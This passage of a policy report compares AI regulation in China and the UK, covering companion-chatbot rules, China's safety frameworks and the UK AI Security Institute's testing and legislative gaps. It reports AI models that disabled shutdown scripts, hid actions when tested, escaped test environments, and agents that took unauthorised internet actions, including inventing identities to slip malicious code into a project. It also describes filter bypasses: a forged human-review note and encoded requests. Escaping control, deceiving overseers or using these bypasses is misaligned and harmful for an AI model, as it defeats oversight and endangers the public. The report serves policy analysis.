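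The 31 risks include false information but do not name fraud. The main protections are identity checks on users and labels that make a fake video easier to recognise. The companion rules also ban using emotional manipulation to push someone into decisions against their own interests. If a provider detects that a user is about to suffer a major financial loss, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

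Children get the strictest protection. A company may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and needs a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to a child under 14. It must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits. Parents must be able to block characters, restrict spending and see summaries of use. China already limited children's time on video games, and Singer and Sheehan describe the companion rules as the first to apply this anti-addiction approach to AI.

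The rules also protect adults from emotional dependence. Companies may not design a service to replace real relationships, and must remind users to take a break after two hours. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that US state laws on AI companions concentrate on suicide, sexual content and children, and that no dedicated statute forbids making adults dependent. The article also identifies a weakness in the Chinese rules, which require companies to report usage times and safety measures in their assessments but do not list dependence as a separate item.

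None of the 31 risks in the standard concerns a model's ability to help build a weapon or escape human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss those dangers but is not binding.

### What companies contributed

The state issued the rules, but companies helped write the test. The standard names 41 drafting organisations, 23 of them companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Two more of these companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments but then published no safety framework of their own, though they evidently had staff who could work on safety rules, at least for content. The list doesn't show who proposed which pass mark, so the companies may have weakened the standard, made it workable or contributed only their names.

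Public consultation appears to have changed the companion rules considerably. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) invited comments by email or post from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. Three of the draft's most burdensome provisions did not survive in their original form:

- **Scope.** The draft covered any product that simulates a personality and interacts emotionally with people, which could have included almost every chatbot. The final rules cover only "ongoing" emotional interaction and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools.
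- **Training data.** The draft required separate consent before a company trained a model on any of a user's conversations. The final rules require it only for sensitive personal information.
- **Self-harm.** Under the draft, a human had to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. The final rules tell the company to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC would soften the training-data provision, because nearly all Chinese developers rely on users' conversations. It is hard to know whether companies' comments led to the change or officials had their own worries about competitiveness.

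While the rules were in draft, the standards committee called for submissions for a technical standard to accompany them. Singer and Sheehan thought a key issue for that standard would be how to define an emotional interaction. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, suggested that the rules should cover a conversation that shows any two of three signs: the system reads the user's emotions, it changes its answers accordingly, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. The definition will determine how far the rules reach, so setting it gives a technical committee considerable power.

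Companies have also adopted self-regulatory pacts on AI agents. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu and other internet firms joined one on personal data in July 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and a state research academy, launched a broader one in November. An industry association and the academy were involved in the pacts.

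### Enforcement

The CAC enforces the companion rules together with the police and other ministries. The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and the maximum is 200,000 yuan even when someone's life or health has been harmed. By comparison, California can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million for one violation of SB 53. Chinese regulators have stronger tools than fines, though. They can suspend a service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it.

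The largest companies reacted before anyone had fined them. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen had about 166 million. On the day the rules took effect, both removed the companions that users had created. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba cited uncertainty about the rules. Some users lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives.

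Smaller apps kept running, and ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four characters, all tutors, but a child can avoid it by registering with an adult's identity number. Just Security warns that users may move to apps that comply less. Only one of the 133 services newly filed in September and October offered human-like interaction.

Campaigns and police cases have concentrated on false information and missing labels. The February issue of law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) records a CAC crackdown on falsehoods spread without an AI label. Police in Shanxi province publicised five cases of AI-made rumours, according to the June issue, which also lists a penalty for someone who attracted customers with a fake video of a police interview. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports sanctions over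 labelling against two ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying and the generator Jimeng AI. These cases are too few to show how often the authorities enforce the rules, but most involve deception, which many other countries also treat as a harm.

Private lawsuits play little part in China's system. California lets people sue the maker of a companion chatbot, and the threat of damages gives the company a reason to decide for itself how to prevent harm. Chinese officials prescribe more of the precautions in advance. This difference fits the explanation from American law and politics, but the inherited-mandate explanation fits it at least as well. The CAC regulated online content and the industry ministry tested telecoms devices before either took on AI.

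### Safety and political control

The government's stated aims for the companion rules are broad. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists them as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and individual rights. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports a similar account from a CAC official and describes emotional dependence as a growing problem.

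Critics think political control is the rules' main aim. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules up to then, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. According to CSET's note on *Cybersecurity Technology*, a related draft standard for data labelling, the standard defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

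The filing requirement is the critics' best evidence. It applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, so it depends on a service's political reach. Software that a bank used internally to reject loan applicants unfairly would probably fall outside it, however many people it harmed. The list of risks supports the critics less than one might expect. Only three of the 31 are plainly political (subversion, damage to national security or the national image, and separatism), although "false and harmful information" can cover much more if officials want it to.

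The criticism also fits the older rules better than the newest. Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that earlier regulation concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on human-like chatbots. The new companion rules ban virtual partners for children, which does not obviously protect the Party, and Singer and Sheehan see these rules as a significant move beyond content control. However, the rules still include a long list of forbidden political content.

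A government can call almost anything harmful. If the comparison counts criticism of the Party as a harm, China has an enormous number of present-harm safeguards, and the label no longer distinguishes protecting people from controlling them. Excluding the Chinese rules would be just as misleading, because they give children real protection. It is better to judge each provision by whether it protects an identifiable person from an injury that people would recognise without sharing the government's politics. The limits on AI companions for minors and the ban on price discrimination pass that test, but the ban on harming the national image fails it. Whether the labelling rules pass depends on whether officials use them against swindlers or critics.

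## Whether China's frontier-risk frameworks bind anyone

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers AI-aided weapons and loss of control, but it has no legal force. Whether the Chinese state has produced a catastrophic-risk safeguard therefore depends partly on whether companies treat official advice as law.

### Three versions in three years

TC260, the standards committee that also wrote the chatbot tests, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The aims stated in its introduction are to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus on AI safety. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, both during China's annual cybersecurity week.

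The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the work. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found that version's acknowledgments list Alibaba and Huawei alongside universities and research laboratories. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a CAC technical centre helped draft version 3.0. As with the chatbot tests, companies contributed but officials ran the process, whereas in the United States companies ran it and sometimes took outside advice.

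Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, and those that arise when people use it. Version 2.0 added a third group, "derivative" risks to society at large, such as job losses and AI escaping human control.

Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists three factors: where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. These determine which of five levels a risk falls into, from low to extremely serious. A model running a power grid would presumably be graded a higher risk than the same model planning school timetables.

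These grades depend partly on the application, unlike the capability thresholds in American frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, called for specific precautions once a model could do specific things, whoever used it. Sheehan and Singer find the Chinese system "a bit bureaucratic" and note that its drafters want each sector's regulator to adapt it. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

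### Weapons, open models and loss of control

Version 2.0 pairs risks with technical countermeasures. Three of the pairs concern catastrophe.

| Risk | What the drafters feared | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Terrorists could obtain knowledge that a model absorbed in training or looks up while answering | Exclude sensitive data on these subjects from training |
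| Open models, which anyone can download | Defects could spread to every product built on a model, and criminals could train malicious versions | Strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread |
| Loss of control | AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | Keep final decisions with humans, and install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |

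Developers could follow the advice about weapons data, and inspectors with access to the data could check whether they had. The advice on open models amounts to a call for more study, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Still, they call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers.

Version 1.0 already included the loss-of-control scenario, but without the sudden leap. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports how two Chinese experts interpreted the changes in version 2.0. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in governance logic. Hong Yanqing, the legal scholar on the standards committee, wrote that AI must not threaten human survival. Sheehan and Singer suggest another motive: an AI beyond human control would also be beyond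 the Communist Party's control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some loss of control as having already happened. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid what they had done once they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. It names no company, but the last example closely matches the OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face. The preface warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can predict or control. The framework also calls for research into shared guidelines on "catastrophic risks", but the same paragraph makes promoting innovation the first priority.

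Version 3.0 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms, and open models because anyone can strip their safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. Chinese developers argue that open models help defenders, and a recent case supports them. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Hugging Face analysed the July intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

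### Routes from guidance to law

Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary US AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. The chatbot tests set a precedent by going from a technical document to a recommended national standard. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the Framework. Standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. No comparable standard has yet required developers to test for weapons or loss of control.

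China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI for the first time. Under the new article, the state supports AI research, improves ethics guidelines and strengthens risk monitoring and oversight. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that the article is in a chapter on what the state should do and creates no new binding duties for developers.

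Emergency planning looks more promising. In February 2025 the government added AI security to a list of dangers in its national emergency plan, together with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi Jinping, China's president, called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. TC260 then issued a guide for generative AI services in September 2025, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of response:

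1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

The guide is advisory. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommends automatically monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the first two phases, prevention and monitoring, are underdeveloped and that frameworks like Anthropic's could fill the gap. Writing such a framework would count as prevention, and repeating its tests at set intervals would count as monitoring. Under the framework, a developer would agree in advance to restrict access to a model if, for example, it began to give useful help with making a pathogen.

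Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require both the tests and the frameworks, which is good evidence that neither was compulsory when they wrote. They also conclude that existing Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and security, and contain little about preventing catastrophe.

The measures of 2026 have not closed the gap. The May guidelines on AI agents call on developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, but they too are only guidance. The AI export controls China introduced in the autumn might in principle restrict the release of a dangerous model, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded in late October that they did not mean the end of open models.

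A general AI law could impose the missing duties, but China has not passed one. The State Council announced soon after ChatGPT's release that it would work towards a draft, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). On 3 November 2026 an official of the national planning agency again promised faster work on "comprehensive" legislation, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed that China had no national AI statute. Three days later, the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee's only decision on AI was to ratify the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization.

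### Laboratories and industry bodies

The closest Chinese equivalent to an American safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit, and Concordia AI. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or withhold the model from the public.

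The framework's limits cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents, and the framework lists existing tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills that could measure this. It also recommends predicting a model's abilities before training begins. The laboratory also published results from its own risk evaluations, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the work as building on global best practice. The Chinese laboratory seems to have adopted ideas from American companies, much as the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice did. But the laboratory and Concordia AI offered their framework as a model for other developers, which are free to ignore it.

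The industry's own promises are less demanding. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields". Five more companies signed it, bringing the total that had signed at least one version to 22, but DeepSeek did not sign the revision. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote include no level of danger at which a company would stop.

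The revised commitments appeared at an event of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 during the AI summit in France (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at China's main AI conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about AI-aided weapons. Its main role may be diplomatic, and perhaps temporary. Geopolitechs expects the new World AI Cooperation Organization to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance (*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*).

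More of the testing happens at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute. In November 2025 it published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and rated two high-risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* records that the academy later added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. But companies choose whether to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the academy inviting them to register for the 2026 round.

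The testers also disagree with some of their colleagues about priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a state-affiliated think tank, apparently the same academy, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Less than a year later, version 3.0 cited cases of models that had evaded human control.

### What Chinese developers have published

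METR and the Future of Life Institute reviewed five Chinese companies between them and found a full safety framework at none. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory counts as a frontier developer, one of six Chinese developers has such a framework.

Evidence of dangerous-capability tests is also thin. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks but has not released the results, though the Shanghai laboratory has published its own. Outsiders have supplied some of the missing evidence. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors frontier models, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. That month, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment in Britain.

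Chinese companies may have become more careful since the reviews. In its September and October newsletters, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot had limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Some of this followed official warnings about loss of control and AI-aided biology. The timing suggests the warnings may have contributed, but the companies also had commercial and foreign-policy reasons to look careful, and a company could as easily stage a release because it is short of computing power as because of a regulator.

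The companies without frameworks have people who could write them. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference. Its writing group recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and setting thresholds in advance, at least where the damage might be widespread and irreversible. MiniMax promised much the same when it joined the Seoul commitments, some time after the summit, but has not published a framework.

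### Advice from a regulator that can close a service

There is a serious argument that guidance of this kind compels companies even though it is non-binding. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the law professor Wen Yuheng said that regulators can measure a company's conduct against the guidance, so companies should meet it beforehand. He also expected customers to trust companies that did.

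The argument is stronger in China than it would be in the United States. The CAC decides whether to record a company's filing and can suspend its service, and Chinese companies can rarely defeat a regulator in court. A cautious manager might well follow every suggestion from such an agency. The guidance may also become a standard later, in which case early compliance saves money. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a division of labour in version 3.0 that is consistent with this argument: companies bear the main responsibility and assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

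Companies do not appear to treat guidance like law. ByteDance and Alibaba removed user-made AI companions on the day binding rules took effect. The Framework's warnings about weapons and loss of control have been public since 2024 but have drawn no comparable visible reaction. An official at the CAC's technical centre also told state media that regular professional tests of safety guardrails were still missing, which makes it hard to see how regulators would measure companies against the Framework.

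Publication is an imperfect measure, because a company can follow the Framework without publishing anything, and may report to officials in private. Outsiders could not distinguish a developer that quietly removed pathogen research from its training data from one that ignored the advice. But the Framework cannot be assumed to have unseen effects. The known cases of enforcement concern labels, rumours and content, all of which binding rules cover. Until a regulator refuses a filing or orders a change because of a weapons or control risk, the claim that the Framework compels companies is mostly a prediction about how the CAC would behave.

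### Leading on both risks or binding on one

Under current law, companies in China must follow the state's rules on content, but its guidance on catastrophic risk is only advisory. Some evidence still supports the view that the state leads on both kinds of risk. It published a framework on catastrophic risk before any major Chinese developer did, has revised it every year, and guides the bodies that write the standards. Xi also said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

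Anthropic's 2023 policy was also voluntary, but Anthropic wrote it for itself and could apply it the next day by delaying a model. TC260 wrote advice for other people's models and has no power to delay them. If its Framework counts as a finished safeguard, then by the same standard so does the American government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, and the original American split would look weaker too. It seems more accurate to credit the Chinese state with writing, the first of the four jobs, and to say that nobody has yet made the Framework obligatory.

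None of the three explanations fits this outcome well. The one based on American law and politics correctly predicted that the state would write the rules, but also predicted that it would make them binding. If the expertise explanation were right, developers would have written rules first and the state would have followed. The order in China was nearly the reverse, even if some of the ideas came from abroad. Expertise does help explain why the state has imposed no thresholds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the bodies that know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority often haven't used it and lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models.

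Inherited mandates are the best explanation, because the CAC's binding rules are strongest on online content, which it regulated before AI. But a lack of power cannot be the whole reason, because the CAC already requires safety assessments before a chatbot goes public, and the standards committee could add weapons to the 31 risks in the chatbot tests without an AI law. The expanded tests would still miss a model that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did, because the filing requirement covers only services offered to the public.

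## The United Kingdom's testing institute and its laws on present harms

The Chinese state wrote advice about catastrophic risk but has not made developers pass a test on it. The British state has instead tested frontier models since 2023, often before their release, through a government laboratory now called the AI Security Institute. But Parliament has set no standard that a model must meet, so whether Britain has produced any safeguard against catastrophe depends on whether testing counts as one when nobody has to act on the results.

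### A laboratory without a regulator's powers

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. The companies the institute would test thus helped persuade the government that Britain needed it. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit.

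The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the official reasons for creating the institute. Developers tested their own models to no common standard, and outsiders could not check the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, such as checking a chatbot's advice about a weapon against the correct answer, which may be classified. On such questions the state may know more than the developer, contrary to what the expertise explanation assumes.

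According to the same paper, the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for decisions about release.

The AI Security Institute reports an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU's unit for evaluating models has about a third as many people. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provided another £500 million to be shared among model testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

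### What a test measures

Before a test, the developer agrees to give the institute access to a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers will get. The testers then study what the model can do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

The institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of the first kind. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the results. In one set of exercises, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. A longer exercise simulated an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and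 completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A simulation can't show that a model would get past a security team that is monitoring its company's network, but the result was still useful to people other than Anthropic. That month the government wrote to business leaders about the threat, and techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the institute's findings alongside the letter. A company that read the letter and repaired its network became safer, whether or not Anthropic changed anything.

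### What developers changed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. That figure doesn't show how many the developers fixed, but two companies have described specific changes.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found weaknesses in the filters that keep Claude from helping with weapons. The testers could get past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic closed that gap. They also found a way to encode requests that got past the filters on almost any forbidden subject. Anthropic decided that fixing that one weakness would not be enough and redesigned the filter system.

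OpenAI also reported the same month that the institute had examined the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its monitoring system in response.

Both accounts come from the developers, who had reason to present the partnership as a success, and neither describes a delayed release. But the changes were specific, and a company gains little by admitting that its first filter accepted a forged note. In these cases the institute did part of the first job as well as testing, because it influenced the content of the safeguard by showing what a filter had to withstand.

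Other findings have had no known effect on the model concerned. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute could publish the finding and discuss it with OpenAI but could not require a change.

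### Agents that left the test

The institute's tests have also created risks. The AI Security Institute says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the agents under test had directed activity at real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The testers had run the same cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and the institute counted 19 such actions in total. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) attributes 17 to agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these totals don't show which was more likely to take such actions. In the most serious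 case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Ordinary customers would be less likely to see this behaviour, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. The runs had begun on 25 July, so some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. The institute published an account of the incident and, on 1 October, an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

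The incident weakens the assumption that testing can only reduce risk. It also provided evidence about two competing companies' models from the same exercise, which neither company could easily have produced alone. The public also got the tester's account of the incident, whereas it had to rely on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Access by permission

Rowe describes in *MPs on AI* how the institute initially had trouble getting models. This had eased by July 2026, when the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

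This arrangement broke down in September, when Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of tests before release, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The reason became clearer two weeks later. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had checked them. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

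Britain regained access in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico report and the first news of the reversal. The interruption had lasted at least a month for Anthropic's newest model. Asked whether the deal would hold, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

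Those weeks are a rough test of how much the institute's work depends on others. Its staff had the same skills and equipment as before, but they could not examine Mythos 5.1. The lack of a British test did not delay Anthropic in supplying the model to a group of American organisations. A developer's consent was also no longer enough to secure the institute's access to a model, because a foreign government could ask the developer to refuse.

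A British statute would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, but it could not make an American company defy the White House, so Britain might just get new models later. A developer that risked losing British customers would have some reason to argue the institute's case in Washington, though the strength of that reason would depend on how much those customers were worth.

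Today the institute can't compel access, delay a release or fine anyone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, covering all four jobs. Nobody has defined what level of risk is acceptable. No law requires developers to prove safety before release or to report incidents. Public testers have no right to see a model, and no public body can halt a model's deployment. The MPs also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

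### How bias left the remit

The institute's remit was once broader than security. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing from the House of Commons Library, notes that the government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition includes discrimination. The institute's 2023 founding paper named four priorities for early tests: misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of control and "societal impacts", which included biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination.

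In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025), *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said its work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department dealt with those elsewhere, through a competition that funds solutions to bias and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems.

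Kyle was probably right about where most of the effort had gone, but his "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. The institute's current list of research areas includes cyber misuse, alignment, control and AI's influence on people's views, but not bias.

Critics objected for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute in New York, welcomed signs that the team might examine the risks of military AI, but warned that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to the approval of systems that weren't ready. She wanted evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. Her objection seems harder to answer, because an institute that needs a developer's permission to test can't be fully independent of that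 developer, whereas another body could take over the work on bias.

The new remit still includes some present harms. Kyle announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and crimes such as fraud and making child abuse images are present harms. The government kept the harms that police and intelligence services handle and removed those that fall to equality lawyers.

### The frontier bill

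Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won a majority of more than 150 seats that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, it then promised to seek appropriate legislation for the developers of the most powerful models but named no bill.

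The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, relying on media reports, says the bill was expected to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the testing institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. This would have been the kind of ratification the expertise explanation predicts.

The bill did not appear, and in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. That July an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". A new session opened with the King's Speech in May 2026, still without a frontier bill. Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates, records a Liberal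 Democrat MP asking Narayan where the bill was. Narayan answered by describing the government's plan for AI growth.

The events of 2026 made this position harder to defend. Ritchie argues that the case for regulating models rested on hypothetical abilities in 2024 but no longer does, since Mythos has found thousands of new security flaws. Narayan told a Commons committee on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He had still not ruled out compulsory testing by August, when eWeek reported his evidence. eWeek notes that such a law would be difficult to draft because it would have to say whether testers examine only the model or also the agent that someone builds from it, with its tools, passwords and internet access. The agents that escaped in July would probably have been harmless without these additions.

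In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban developing AI far beyond human ability. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government rejected a ban as the wrong approach but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Without government support, the bill was unlikely to become law. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

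By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names one possible route, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill covers hospitals, utilities and other essential services, as well as data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and will require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are considering whether the wider regime should also cover serious AI incidents and near misses, including loss of control.

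If they add such a duty, Britain could have a binding rule on loss of control before it has one for frontier developers. A hospital might have to report that an AI agent had evaded its staff, while the company that trained the model had no equivalent duty to report an escape during testing. The details aren't settled, so ministers could still extend the duty to developers. In the same announcement, Narayan told the companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but for now this is a request.

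### Who regulates present harms

Britain has no general AI law for present harms either. In a 2023 white paper, the government chose to rely on existing regulators, giving them five principles, such as fairness and transparency, for each to apply under its own powers.

| Harm | Main law | Regulator | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Fine for a "nudification" site in 2025 |
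| Misuse of personal data | Data protection law | Information Commissioner's Office | Investigation of X and xAI over the chatbot Grok, opened in February 2026 |
| Discrimination | Equality Act 2010 | Equality and Human Rights Commission | Support for a Black courier's claim over facial recognition checks, settled in 2024 |
| Unsound or unfair financial services | Financial services law | Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Principles on how banks manage the risks of their models |
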